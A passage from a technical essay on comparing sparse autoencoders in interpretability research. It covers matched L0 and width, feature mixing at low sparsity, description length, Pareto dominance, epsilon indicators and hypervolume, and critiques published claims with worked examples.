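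Equal compute would have left the widest SAEs with only about 31 million of the 500 million tokens, which is probably too few. When Karvonen and colleagues scored 16,000-latent SAEs during training, many metrics had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. Equal token counts also disadvantage wide dictionaries, because each latent gets fewer training examples. At an L0 of 50, each latent in a 4,096-latent dictionary activates about 6.1 million times on average over 500 million tokens, but each latent in a 65,536-latent dictionary activates only about 380,000 times.

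At a single width, equal tokens usually mean roughly equal compute. Exceptions include Matryoshka SAEs, which calculate several reconstructions per input, and matching pursuit SAEs, which have to choose their latents in sequence. An encoder that needs more compute may still be worth using. O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that more sophisticated encoders infer sparse codes much better with little extra compute. It makes sense to report both tokens and compute, so that readers can see how much of each an improvement required.

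Similar reconstruction scores don't prove that a difference in training data was harmless. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with baselines trained on 500 million. It concludes that SAEs can behave alike without learning the same latents.

The language model and layer also need to match, as Matryoshka's SCR advantage on Gemma 2 2B disappeared on Pythia-160M.

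Tuning effort is harder for outsiders to check. Researchers may try many learning rates for their own method and run the baseline once with default settings. In SAEBench, an improved training recipe alone moved ReLU SAEs from relatively little absorption to the most of any architecture. The simplest remedy is to give every method the same number of tuning runs, select the best run by the same metric, and report how many runs each method got.

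The last condition is the number and spacing of the trained SAEs. Over all three L0 values, the average error is 0.227 for A and 0.217 for B. Without the SAEs at L0 = 20, both averages would be 0.19. If only B's sweep left out L0 = 20, the averages would be 0.227 for A and 0.19 for B, and B would seem much better. Karvonen and colleagues warn about this problem in one of their own plots, which averages each architecture's scores over L0 values from 40 to 200. They say the plot is meant for seeing how scores change with width, not for comparing architectures, because the architectures' L0 values are spread differently within that range.

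Training more SAEs for one method also gives it more chances of a lucky result, and a denser sweep can increase its hypervolume. For new methods, Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside directly comparable baselines.

### A dictionary with no limit on its width

If width and training cost match, the method with the lower error at the same L0 is usually considered better. This rule can fail badly if widths differ, as shown by the earlier example of a lookup table with a latent for every possible activation.

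This dictionary has a latent for each activation $\mathbf{x}$ that the model can produce, with the direction $\mathbf{x}/\|\mathbf{x}\|$. The encoder takes the dot product of its input with every direction and keeps only the largest. The dot product of $\mathbf{x}$ with its own direction is $\|\mathbf{x}\|$, and its dot product with any other unit vector is smaller. So only the latent for $\mathbf{x}$ is active, with coefficient $\|\mathbf{x}\|$, and the reconstruction is exactly $\mathbf{x}$.

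Each latent is active for a single activation, so there is no pattern to describe, and the dictionary doesn't show what any two inputs have in common. The dictionary would also be absurdly large, since GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and there are therefore $50{,}257^{128}$, or about $10^{602}$, possible texts of 128 tokens.

A finite version would have one latent for each activation in the training data. It would reconstruct the training data perfectly but do badly on new text, so testing on held-out data would reveal this. Comparing at equal width also removes the advantage of adding latents. These two precautions deal with memorisation, but the rule can still fail.

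### Why a correct dictionary can have a higher error

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has to be set correctly, whereas researchers who plot error against L0 treat the choice between 20 and 100 active latents as a matter of preference. If the model represents about 100 concepts at a time, an SAE that can use only 20 latents has to leave out most of those concepts or combine them, and combining them gives a lower error.

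Their proof includes a small case in which two features have the perpendicular directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first feature is present alone in 40% of inputs, both are present in another 40%, and neither is present in the remaining 20%. The SAE can use only one latent per input. When a latent with unit direction $\mathbf{d}$ is active, the squared error is $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$.

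With the correct direction $(1, 0)$, the error is 0 when the first feature is alone and 1 when both are present, so the average is $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. Tilting the direction to $(0.6, 0.4)/\sqrt{0.52}$ makes the error $1 - 0.36/0.52 = 0.308$ when the first feature is alone and $2 - 1/0.52 = 0.077$ when both are present, so the average falls to $0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 = 0.154$.

An SAE can reach zero error in this example with one latent at $(1, 0)$ and another at $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. This is the same arrangement as the absorbing SAE for "starts with S" and "short". The correct dictionary is therefore even further from the lowest error than the 0.154 suggests. However, the example doesn't separate the effect of a low L0 from that of absorption.

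A second proof covers any number of features. Suppose a feature is present but its latent doesn't make the top $k$, while some other latent is active. Tilting the active latent towards the missing feature by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the reconstruction error by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but increases the error on inputs without that feature by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For a small enough tilt, the reduction is larger than the increase, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

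Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a test with five features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an input had two on average. They started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct answer but set its L0 to 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and training mixed some of it into all four of their latents. When they made the correlations negative, training mixed in a negative amount instead.

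In their main experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 perpendicular features with random correlations. On average, 11 features were present at once, so the true L0 was 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned the true features. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

They then built an SAE from the true features and also restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE with the mixed latents. With the same width, L0 and data, the wrong dictionary had 44% less error. A method that always found the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods on a standard plot at every L0 below the true one.

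The best L0 also depends on the width. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Comparing a narrow and a wide SAE at the same L0 can therefore put one near its best L0 and the other far below its own.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether there is a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how similar the decoder directions are. Directions are more alike when many latents contain a piece of the same feature. In the synthetic data, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing was also best at roughly that L0. Most of the public SAEs they looked up have an L0 below 100.

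The evidence for an L0 of 200 is much weaker than the evidence from synthetic data. Some of the similarity curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. Karvonen and colleagues recommended 50 to 150 after looking at more metrics. There were signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, no single value is right for the whole dictionary.

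In the invented comparison, if the true L0 is near 100, B's lead at an L0 of 20 comes from the range where mixing features lowers the error, so A's small lead at 100 deserves more weight. If the true L0 is several hundred, all six SAEs are too sparse and none of the differences in error is good evidence. Comparing error at a matched L0 is still useful for spotting methods that train badly, but low error needs support from a metric that would detect mixed latents.

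Other properties can differ even when L0 and error are nearly equal. *Beyond SAEs* reports explained variance of 0.96 for TopK and 0.95 for Matryoshka at an L0 of 32. TopK scores 0.90 and Matryoshka 0.67 on a measure of how similar the dictionaries from different training seeds are.

### What an average L0 hides

L0 is an average over inputs, and two SAEs with the same average can distribute their active latents very differently. Suppose half of all inputs are simple and half are complex. An SAE that uses 50 latents on each might have errors of 0.10 and 0.34, which average 0.22. If it used 20 on the simple ones and 80 on the complex ones, the errors might be 0.12 and 0.26, which average 0.19. L0 is 50 in both cases and the directions could be identical, but the second SAE has a lower error. (These numbers are invented too.)

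The second proof in *Sparse but Wrong* is a good argument for letting the number of active latents vary between inputs. It applies whenever some inputs contain more than $k$ features. A TopK SAE with $k$ set to the true average is still too sparse for every input above that average, so training can still reward mixing features even at the "correct" L0.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, take this idea further by choosing the number of latents from the text itself. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10 and trained a linear model to predict the rating $c$ from the activation at the last token. The prediction then sets the number of active latents:

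$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(c/10 - 0.5)}}.$$

A text with a predicted complexity of 3.18 gets 95 latents, and one with a predicted complexity of 9.19 gets 298. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents ranged from 96 to 291, with an average of 214. The average doesn't show that someone explaining a complex text would have about three times as many latents to read as someone explaining a simple one.

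Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK had lower error than seven baselines at equivalent sparsity on a range of language models. They say it "transcends traditional Pareto Frontier, achieving results unreachable by other SAEs". This claim is strong enough to justify checking what they matched.

| Condition | AdaptiveK | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training data | 250,000 last-token activations | The same |
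| Sparsity settings | $k$ from 20 to 320, set by the text | Six settings for each method |
| Outside information | Complexity ratings from GPT-4.1-mini | None |

The methods are compared at the same width and with the same amount of data, which rules out two common causes of misleading improvements. But 250,000 activations in batches of 2,048 give only about 122 training steps, and the SAEs in SAEBench were trained on 2,000 times as much data. After so few steps, the curves may mostly show which method learns fastest at the start. Yao and colleagues don't mention tuning the baselines separately or repeating runs with different seeds. They also used the same six penalties for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Phi models, although the same penalty can produce quite different sparsity on different models.

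The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the complexity ratings either. Of the baselines, only TopK uses the same number of latents on every input, although Yao and colleagues describe existing methods as having a fixed sparsity. BatchTopK varies that number without any ratings. A useful control would keep AdaptiveK's spread of $k$ values but assign them to texts at random. If the error stayed the same, the ratings would not be helping to reduce it.

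Some baselines matched or beat AdaptiveK's scores at more than ten times its L0. Yao and colleagues discount them because an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly. But that argument applies to an SAE with an L0 of 1 and unlimited width, while these baselines have a high L0 and the same 16,384 latents as AdaptiveK. They are less sparse and more accurate, which is the usual trade-off.

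The reported numbers also vary between tables by more than some of the effects. For the default settings on Gemma 2 2B, explained variance is 0.743 in one table and 0.80 in another, both with an average of 214 active latents. Raising the average to 415 increased explained variance only from 0.743 to 0.789.

AdaptiveK's other results have similar problems. It had less absorption than the SAEBench SAEs. Yao and colleagues find this especially impressive given how little data it used, but an SAE that has barely trained may not have learned the specific latents that do the absorbing, just as dead latents made the early ReLU SAEs in SAEBench look good. AdaptiveK's large lead on SCR was measured on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect is too small for that test.

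Yao and colleagues also say AdaptiveK takes less than a sixth of the training time, because it needs one run while other methods need a run for each of six sparsity settings. But one run gives only one average L0, and they had to change the range of $k$ and train again to get averages of 313 and 415. A single AdaptiveK run took 11,084 minutes and each baseline run took about 13,800, so the saving per SAE is closer to 20%. The results make a reasonable case for trying AdaptiveK in a full-length training run, but they don't show that it beats well-trained baselines.

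### Pricing a dictionary in bits

Matching L0 and width one at a time leaves no way to compare a narrow SAE that uses many latents with a wide one that uses few. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, convert both into a single price. They imagine sending a large set of activations to someone as lists of active latents, together with the decoder that turns the lists back into activations. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so over enough activations its cost becomes negligible and they leave it out. For each active latent, the sender has to say which one it is and how strong it is. Identifying one latent out of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits, and if the strength takes $q$ bits, the cost per activation is at most about

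$$L_0 \times (q + \log_2 M).$$

The description-length rule is to fix an acceptable error, train SAEs with various widths and L0 values that reach it, and choose the one with the shortest description.

Their example is a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. With 7 bits for each strength, the cost is $65 \times (7 + 14.6) = 1{,}405$ bits. Sending all 768 entries of the activation directly, at 7 bits each, costs 5,376. For the lookup table with a latent for every possible 128-token text, the formula gives $1 \times (7 + 1{,}999) = 2{,}006$ bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, which is the result of multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them.)

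The lookup table therefore does worse than the ordinary SAE, but by less than the published figure suggests. The comparison also favors the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two are exact. Most of the lookup table's size is in its decoder, which the formula leaves out. Leaving it out is reasonable when a decoder of normal size is used for billions of tokens, but not when the decoder has $10^{602}$ directions.

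Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same error but different widths and L0 values. The widest, sparsest SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits, and the narrowest had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its latents looked like pen strokes. The result is encouraging, but it depends on looking at the latents and deciding that strokes are the right answer.

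Suppose all the SAEs in the invented comparison have 16,384 latents, so each active latent takes $7 + 14 = 21$ bits. At an error of 0.21, B needs 50 latents, or 1,050 bits, while A needs about 58 by interpolation, or 1,225 bits. At an error of 0.17, B needs 2,100 bits and A about 1,925. The ranking still reverses, because at equal widths the number of bits is just L0 multiplied by a constant. Counting bits therefore can't settle a comparison that L0 leaves open.

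Description length can penalise merged latents when L0 favours them. Suppose "red" and "triangle" each occur in a quarter of inputs, independently. If we count only whether each latent is active, the description length of a latent is its entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. Two separate latents have an L0 of 0.50 and take $2H(0.25) = 1.62$ bits. An SAE with latents for "red only", "triangle only" and "red triangle" has a lower L0, 0.44, but takes $2H(0.1875) + H(0.0625) = 1.73$ bits.

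With a stronger correlation, where red triangles make up 20% of inputs and each concept occurs alone in 5%, the merged version now needs fewer bits: 1.29, while the separate latents still need 1.62. Better compression therefore doesn't guarantee correct latents, and *Sparse but Wrong* finds the most problems when concepts are correlated.

Minimizing description length doesn't automatically prevent absorption either. In the earlier example, 25% of inputs start with S and 5% are the word "short". Separate latents take $H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 1.10$ bits, and the absorbing version takes $H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 1.01$. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code that fixes this for concepts in a hierarchy. It encodes the specific latent only when the general one is active, which takes $H(0.25) + 0.25 \times H(0.20) = 0.99$ bits. The non-absorbing dictionary now has a slightly shorter description, but only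 because the researcher specified which concept contains which.

Comparing SAEs by description length requires them to have nearly equal error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this makes description length unsuitable for choosing L0 at a fixed width, since changing L0 changes the error. Reaching the same error with every method also takes many training runs.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a fuller bit count that also includes the bits needed to correct the remaining error and the bits for the dictionary itself, which are spread over the tokens it serves. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) leaves the dictionary out of the count and treats polysemanticity, the mixing of several concepts in one latent, as a third quantity to trade against sparsity and error.

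## When one method dominates another

Even at equal widths and matching L0 values, B has lower error at 20 and 50 active latents, but A has lower error at 100. To call either one better overall, a researcher would have to decide how much error an extra active latent is worth. That decision is unnecessary under Pareto dominance, where one result is at least as good as the other on every metric.

### Two SAEs

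In these definitions, lower is better on every metric, so we replace a score like explained variance with unexplained variance. Let $p$ and $q$ be two SAEs with scores $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and $q_1, \dots, q_m$.

- $p$ weakly dominates $q$ if $p_i \le q_i$ on every metric.
- $p$ dominates $q$ if, in addition, $p_i < q_i$ on at least one metric.
- $p$ strictly dominates $q$ if $p_i < q_i$ on every metric.

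If neither SAE weakly dominates the other, they are incomparable.

B's SAE at (20, 0.27) dominates A's at (20, 0.30), but not strictly, because both have an L0 of 20. An SAE at (19, 0.27) would strictly dominate A's. B's SAE at (20, 0.27) and A's at (50, 0.22) are incomparable, because B's is sparser but A's is more accurate.

These names follow *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003). Some people call ordinary dominance "strict" to distinguish it from weak dominance (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021, *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*).

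If two SAEs have exactly the same L0 and are compared on only one other metric, one dominates the other unless they tie on that metric too. So "B dominates A at L0 = 20" means only that B had lower error at that L0.

### Two sets of SAEs

Comparing methods means comparing sets of SAEs, and Zitzler and colleagues extend the definitions to sets.

| Relation | Condition |
|---|---|
| B weakly dominates A | For every SAE of A, some SAE of B weakly dominates it |
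| B is better than A | B weakly dominates A, but A does not weakly dominate B |
| B dominates A | For every SAE of A, some SAE of B dominates it |
| B strictly dominates A | For every SAE of A, some SAE of B strictly dominates it |

"Better" is the relation most authors have in mind. If B's scores were (20, 0.27), (50, 0.22) and (100, 0.16), B would be better than A but would not dominate it, because B would only equal A at 50 and 100. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, say that "better" rests on the most general assumption about people's preferences. Whichever of A's SAEs someone likes most, B has one at least as good on every metric.

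With the real scores in the example, the methods are incomparable because neither dominates the other. B dominates A's SAEs at L0 values of 20 and 50, but no SAE of B dominates A's third, whose error of 0.16 is below B's lowest error of 0.17, which is enough to keep B from dominating the whole set. A doesn't dominate B either, because A's only SAE with an L0 of 20 or less has an error of 0.30, and B's has an error of 0.27.

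B is also better at most of the sparsity levels tested, but this is a much weaker claim because it depends on which levels the laboratory picked. If the laboratory added SAEs at 150 and 200 and A stayed ahead there, B would go from being better at two levels out of three to two out of five, with no change to either method. An accurate claim has to name the range, stating that B dominates A over the tested L0 values of 20 and 50 and that A has the lower error at 100. Straight lines between the points cross at an L0 of 75, but a change of 0.01 in one score would move the crossing a long way.

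A researcher who knows how much an extra latent must lower the error to be worth adding can still choose between incomparable methods. Going from B's SAE at 20 to B's SAE at 50 lowers the error by 0.002 per extra latent, and going from there to A's SAE at 100 lowers it by 0.001. B at 20 is the best choice for a researcher who requires more than 0.002 per latent, B at 50 for one who requires between 0.001 and 0.002, and A at 100 for one who would accept less than 0.001. The other three SAEs are not the best choice at any threshold.

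Unmatched L0 values can hide dominance. Suppose A also had an SAE at (35, 0.26), which is on the straight line between its first two points. B's line is lower there, at 0.24, but neither of B's nearby SAEs dominates the new one, because the SAE at 20 has a higher error, 0.27, and the SAE at 50 uses more latents. Interpolation solves this problem, but only over the L0 range that both sweeps cover. If B's sparsest SAE had an L0 of 21, it could not dominate A's SAE at 20 however low its error was, and interpolation would not help.

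### More metrics make dominance rarer

Suppose two methods are equally good, and chance decides which scores better on each of $m$ metrics. If the metrics are independent and ties never happen, the first method wins on all of them with probability $2^{-m}$, and so does the second. As Allmendinger and colleagues show, one of the two therefore dominates with probability

$$2 \times 2^{-m} = 2^{1-m}.$$

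This is 50% for two metrics, 12.5% for four and 0.8% for eight. Metrics that tie by design, such as a matched L0, don't count towards $m$.

So dominance on two metrics is little evidence by itself, while dominance on eight independent metrics would be unlikely to happen by luck. But even a new method with an 80% chance of winning on each of those eight metrics would win on all of them only 17% of the time, so failing to dominate on a large benchmark is weak evidence against a method. Matryoshka, for example, led on most of the SAEBench metrics but didn't dominate any of the four architectures that beat it on loss recovered.

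The effect is even stronger when there are many candidates. Allmendinger and colleagues generated artificial optimisation problems with 1,024 possible solutions each and counted the solutions that no other solution dominated. These made up fewer than 5% of the solutions with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

Real metrics are correlated, which changes these probabilities. For two metrics, suppose the differences between the methods' scores follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, quote a formula by Sheppard for the probability that both differences are positive. Doubling it, to count wins by either method, gives

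$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, one method dominates 86% of the time, and with a correlation of −0.9, only 14% of the time.

The general case of many metrics has no simple formula, but the case where every pair has a correlation of 0.5 does. By an identity from Pinasco and colleagues, the probability that a given method wins on all $m$ metrics is then the average of $U^m$, where $U$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. That average is $1/(m+1)$. Either method could be the winner, so the probability that one dominates the other is $2/(m+1)$.

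| Metrics | Independent | Every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 22% |

With eight metrics, even this moderate correlation makes accidental dominance about 28 times as likely.

Counting several versions of the same measurement as separate wins is therefore a mistake. Suppose a new method wins on squared error, explained variance, loss recovered and the increase in cross-entropy. On a fixed dataset, the first two always rank SAEs identically, because the variance that divides the squared error doesn't depend on the SAE. The last two do too, because the cross-entropy of the original model and of the zeroed model don't depend on the SAE either. The four wins are therefore at most two separate results. A method with no real advantage would win on four independent metrics 6% of the time, but it would win on these four at least 25% of the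 time if the two underlying results are independent or positively correlated, and 43% of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

Chanin found that only seven of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish four variants of a Matryoshka SAE. Four of the seven were reconstruction metrics, two were sae-probes with different numbers of latents, and the last was RAVEL. It makes more sense to treat these as three groups than as seven metrics. If two methods are equally good, the chance that one dominates the other by accident is 1.6% with seven independent metrics and 25% with three.

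Chanin also measured how similarly the metrics rank SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across four deliberately different SAEs, but only 0.08 across the four Matryoshka variants. Rankings of four items are crude, and noise in the scores also pushes the correlation towards zero. Still, a researcher testing a small change to a training recipe should expect the metrics to conflict and, most of the time, neither version to dominate the other.

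### Allowing small losses

Ordinary dominance treats a loss of 0.0001 on one metric the same as a collapse. Epsilon dominance allows losses up to a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. B $\varepsilon$-dominates A if, for every SAE of A, B has an SAE that is worse by at most $\varepsilon$ on each metric. The smallest tolerance that works is the additive epsilon indicator of Zitzler and colleagues:

$$I(B, A) = \max_{a \in A}\ \min_{b \in B}\ \max_{i}\ (b_i - a_i).$$

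To calculate $I(B, A)$, we match each SAE of A with the SAE of B that comes closest to weakly dominating it, and measure how far that SAE of B falls short on its worst metric. The indicator is the largest of these shortfalls. In the example, B falls short only at 100, by 0.01, so $I(B, A) = 0.01$. A falls short by 0.03 at 20 and by 0.01 at 50, so $I(A, B) = 0.03$.

The indicator has to compare the two sets directly. Zitzler and colleagues proved that when sets can be of any size, no finite list of scores calculated for each set separately can identify exactly when one set is better than another. By the two epsilon values, B is better than A exactly when $I(B, A) \le 0$ and $I(A, B) > 0$. In the example, both values are positive, which confirms that the methods are incomparable.

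With a tolerance of 0.005, neither method $\varepsilon$-dominates the other. With 0.01, B $\varepsilon$-dominates A, but A doesn't $\varepsilon$-dominate B. With 0.03, each $\varepsilon$-dominates the other, so the test no longer separates them. Because the result depends on the tolerance, a laboratory that set it at 0.01 after seeing B's deficit would be choosing the winner.

A tolerance needs a justification from outside the comparison, preferably how much the loss would matter in use. Between an L0 of 50 and 100, B's error falls by 0.0008 per extra latent. If that rate continued, B would need about 12 more latents to make up its deficit of 0.01 at an L0 of 100. A laboratory might decide that reading 112 latents instead of 100 is acceptable. It could also measure how much an extra 0.01 of unexplained variance reduces performance on the task it cares about, such as detecting a concept or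 steering the model.

Noise limits how small a difference a laboratory can detect. For one public SAE, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before a change of evaluation seed is unlikely to explain the difference. The threshold was 0.004 for sae-probes with one latent, 0.016 for autointerp and 0.035 for the standard sparse-probing test with one latent. A tolerance of 0.01 on autointerp would therefore be too small to check with one evaluation per SAE. If the noise is larger than any acceptable loss, the laboratory needs more runs rather than a larger tolerance, because noise in a metric doesn't make a large loss harmless.

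Each metric should have its own tolerance, because a single $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would mean a hundredth of a latent for L0 and a percentage point for unexplained variance. Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, recommend rescaling every metric to run from 0 to 1, and observe that researchers often ignore differences in scale. After rescaling, however, the tolerance depends on the best and worst SAEs in the comparison.

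Whether a method falls within a percentage tolerance can depend on whether you measure explained or unexplained variance. At an L0 of 100, B's unexplained variance is 0.17 and A's is 0.16, so B is about 6% worse. Their explained variances are 0.83 and 0.84, so B is only about 1% worse by that measure. A tolerance of 5% would accept B on explained variance and reject it on unexplained variance.

The epsilon indicator also depends only on the largest deficit. Lopes, Martins and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Dominance Move (MIP-DoM) Indicator for Multi- and Many-objective Optimization*, give an example with ten metrics, where one result scores 0 on the first nine and 1 on the last, and another scores 1 on the first nine and 0 on the last. The first is better on nine metrics, but the indicator is 1 in both directions. They recommend adding up the changes one set would need to dominate the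 other, which gives 1 for the first result and 9 for the second. In the running example, the totals are 0.01 for B and 0.04 for A. Adding changes across metrics brings back the problem of units, though, so the simplest option is to report every deficit along with the largest.

### A claim of Pareto improvement

Papers on SAEs often describe a new method as a Pareto improvement, usually meaning that it dominates the old one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, make this claim for a small change to the encoder. Each latent has a row of encoder weights, $\mathbf{e}_i$, and a decoder direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$. Ordinary training does not constrain the dot product $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$, and in the public SAEs they examined, its values clustered near 0 and near 1. Aligned training fixes it at 1 for every latent.

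The reason is easiest to see in an SAE with one latent and no biases. If the activation is $\mathbf{x} = c\,\mathbf{d}$ with $c > 0$, the latent's coefficient is $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{x} = c\,(\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d})$. The reconstruction is exact only if this coefficient equals $c$, which requires $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d} = 1$.

Brzozowski and Chung claim Pareto improvements on "the SAEBench benchmarks" across several models, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Their main comparison covers a middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionary sizes of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and four values of the sparsity penalty. They trained the SAEs on 50 million tokens.

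| Comparison | Scores | Result for aligned training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAEs, both models, three widths | Explained variance, loss recovered | Ahead at all four sparsity levels |
| TopK and BatchTopK, Gemma | Reconstruction | Ahead in the "low-sparsity regime" |
| Added to p-annealing, Pythia | Explained variance, loss recovered | Ahead at most levels, slightly behind on loss recovered at the highest sparsity |
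| SCR, width 65,000, Pythia | SCR | Ahead at all levels |
| SCR, width 65,000, Gemma | SCR | Slightly behind up to an L0 of 110, then ahead |

The first row is good evidence that aligned training gives lower reconstruction error. Aligned training won on explained variance in all 24 settings (two models, three widths and four penalties), which would happen about once in 17 million tries if each result were an independent coin flip. The two scores are closely related, so winning on both is weaker evidence than winning on two independent scores would be.

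Brzozowski and Chung report the number of seeds, three, only for the reconstruction scores in the p-annealing comparison, and they give no confidence intervals in the text. The main result was so consistent that these omissions cast little doubt on its direction, but they make the size of the improvement less certain. The "marginal" differences in the p-annealing and SCR comparisons could be noise in either direction.

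Besides chance, a poorly tuned baseline might explain some of the gap. The paper doesn't describe tuning the standard recipe separately, and about 20% of that recipe's latents were dead at a width of 4,000. The paper partly addresses this with a training run on 500 million tokens, compared against SAEBench's own SAEs. Aligned training still had better reconstruction, but this comparison covered only Gemma at the largest width.

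The claim about SAEBench as a whole is too broad. Apart from reconstruction, the only SAEBench quality metric the paper compares is SCR, and on Gemma, aligned training scores worse on SCR at L0 values up to 110. With SCR included, neither method dominates the other. Those L0 values cover more than half of the 50 to 150 range that Karvonen and colleagues recommend. Given Chanin's criticisms of SCR, the worse scores are weak evidence that aligned training does harm, but the same criticisms weaken the favourable SCR results just as much.

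Brzozowski and Chung describe an L0 of 110 or less as "very low sparsity", although fewer active latents means higher sparsity. They then suggest that the SCR advantage grows as the SAE has to be more selective, but it grows as more latents are active. It is therefore unclear which end of the curve they mean by the "low-sparsity regime" for TopK. They could have avoided this by giving L0 values.

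Their results support the narrower claim that, on these two models and at these three widths, aligned ReLU SAEs reconstruct activations better than standard ones at all the sparsity levels tested, and preserve more of the model's performance.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes a similar claim and includes the range of $L_0$ values and the spread of results. It compares TopK with L1-penalised SAEs on synthetic data, using three seeds, and concludes that TopK "dominates the Pareto front at every $L_0$ tested". At $L_0$ values of about 9 to 13, TopK's error was roughly a tenth of the L1 SAEs' error. At an $L_0$ of about 4, TopK recovered all 22 well-represented true features with every seed, while the L1 SAEs recovered 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

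Even here, whether one method dominates depends on the metrics. At the higher L0 values, recovery got worse along a similar curve for both methods, so TopK's clear lead there is in reconstruction. Among the TopK SAEs, going from 4 to 13 active latents cut the reconstruction error from 0.0106 to 0.0003 but also cut the share of features recovered from 100% to 11%. The SAE with 4 active latents therefore dominates on L0 and recovery, but neither SAE dominates on L0 and reconstruction error.

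## Hypervolume and other measures of a whole frontier

Dominance can't rank methods A and B, because their curves cross. To rank them anyway, or to measure the size of an improvement, a laboratory needs a single number that summarises all of a method's SAEs. The usual choice in multi-objective optimisation (the study of problems with conflicting goals) is hypervolume, the amount of metric space that a set of results dominates.

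### Adding up rectangles

Let $S$ be the scores of one method's SAEs, with lower better on every metric. The researcher picks a reference point $r$, which should be worse than any SAE worth counting. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define the hypervolume as

$$H(S) = \Lambda\Big(\bigcup_{p \in S,\ p \le r} [p, r]\Big).$$

Here $[p, r]$ is the box of all points that are no better than $p$ and no worse than $r$ on any metric. The symbol $\Lambda$ stands for area with two metrics, volume with three, and the equivalent with more. Overlaps between boxes count once, and a larger total is better.

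For L0 and unexplained variance, the boxes are rectangles and their union has a staircase-shaped edge. Suppose the reference point is (200, 0.40). Between L0 values of 20 and 50, A's only SAE that is sparse enough has an unexplained variance of 0.30, so A covers a strip 30 wide and $0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10$ high. The other strips work the same way.

| Range of L0 | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 | 30 × 0.10 = 3.0 | 30 × 0.13 = 3.9 |
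| 50 to 100 | 50 × 0.18 = 9.0 | 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 × 0.24 = 24.0 | 100 × 0.23 = 23.0 |
| Total | 36.0 | 36.4 |

B wins by 0.4, or about 1%, but that lead is fragile. If A's error at L0 = 100 had been 0.15 instead of 0.16, A's total would have been 1.0 higher and A would have won. And two-thirds of A's area comes from the last strip, where the laboratory hasn't trained any SAEs.

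Hypervolume also has the same faults as the metrics it combines. The lookup table that Gao and colleagues warned about has an L0 of 1 and no error, so it would score $199 \times 0.40 = 79.6$ out of a possible 80.

### Moving the reference point

With the reference point at (300, 0.40), the last strip is 200 wide instead of 100. A's total becomes 60.0 and B's 59.4, so A scores higher.

For any reference L0 of $R \ge 100$, B's lead is

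$$30 \times 0.03 + 50 \times 0.01 - 0.01\,(R - 100) = 1.4 - 0.01\,(R - 100),$$

which reaches zero at $R = 240$. Nothing about the SAEs changes at 240. A larger $R$ just gives more weight to the error of each method's least sparse SAE, and A has the better one.

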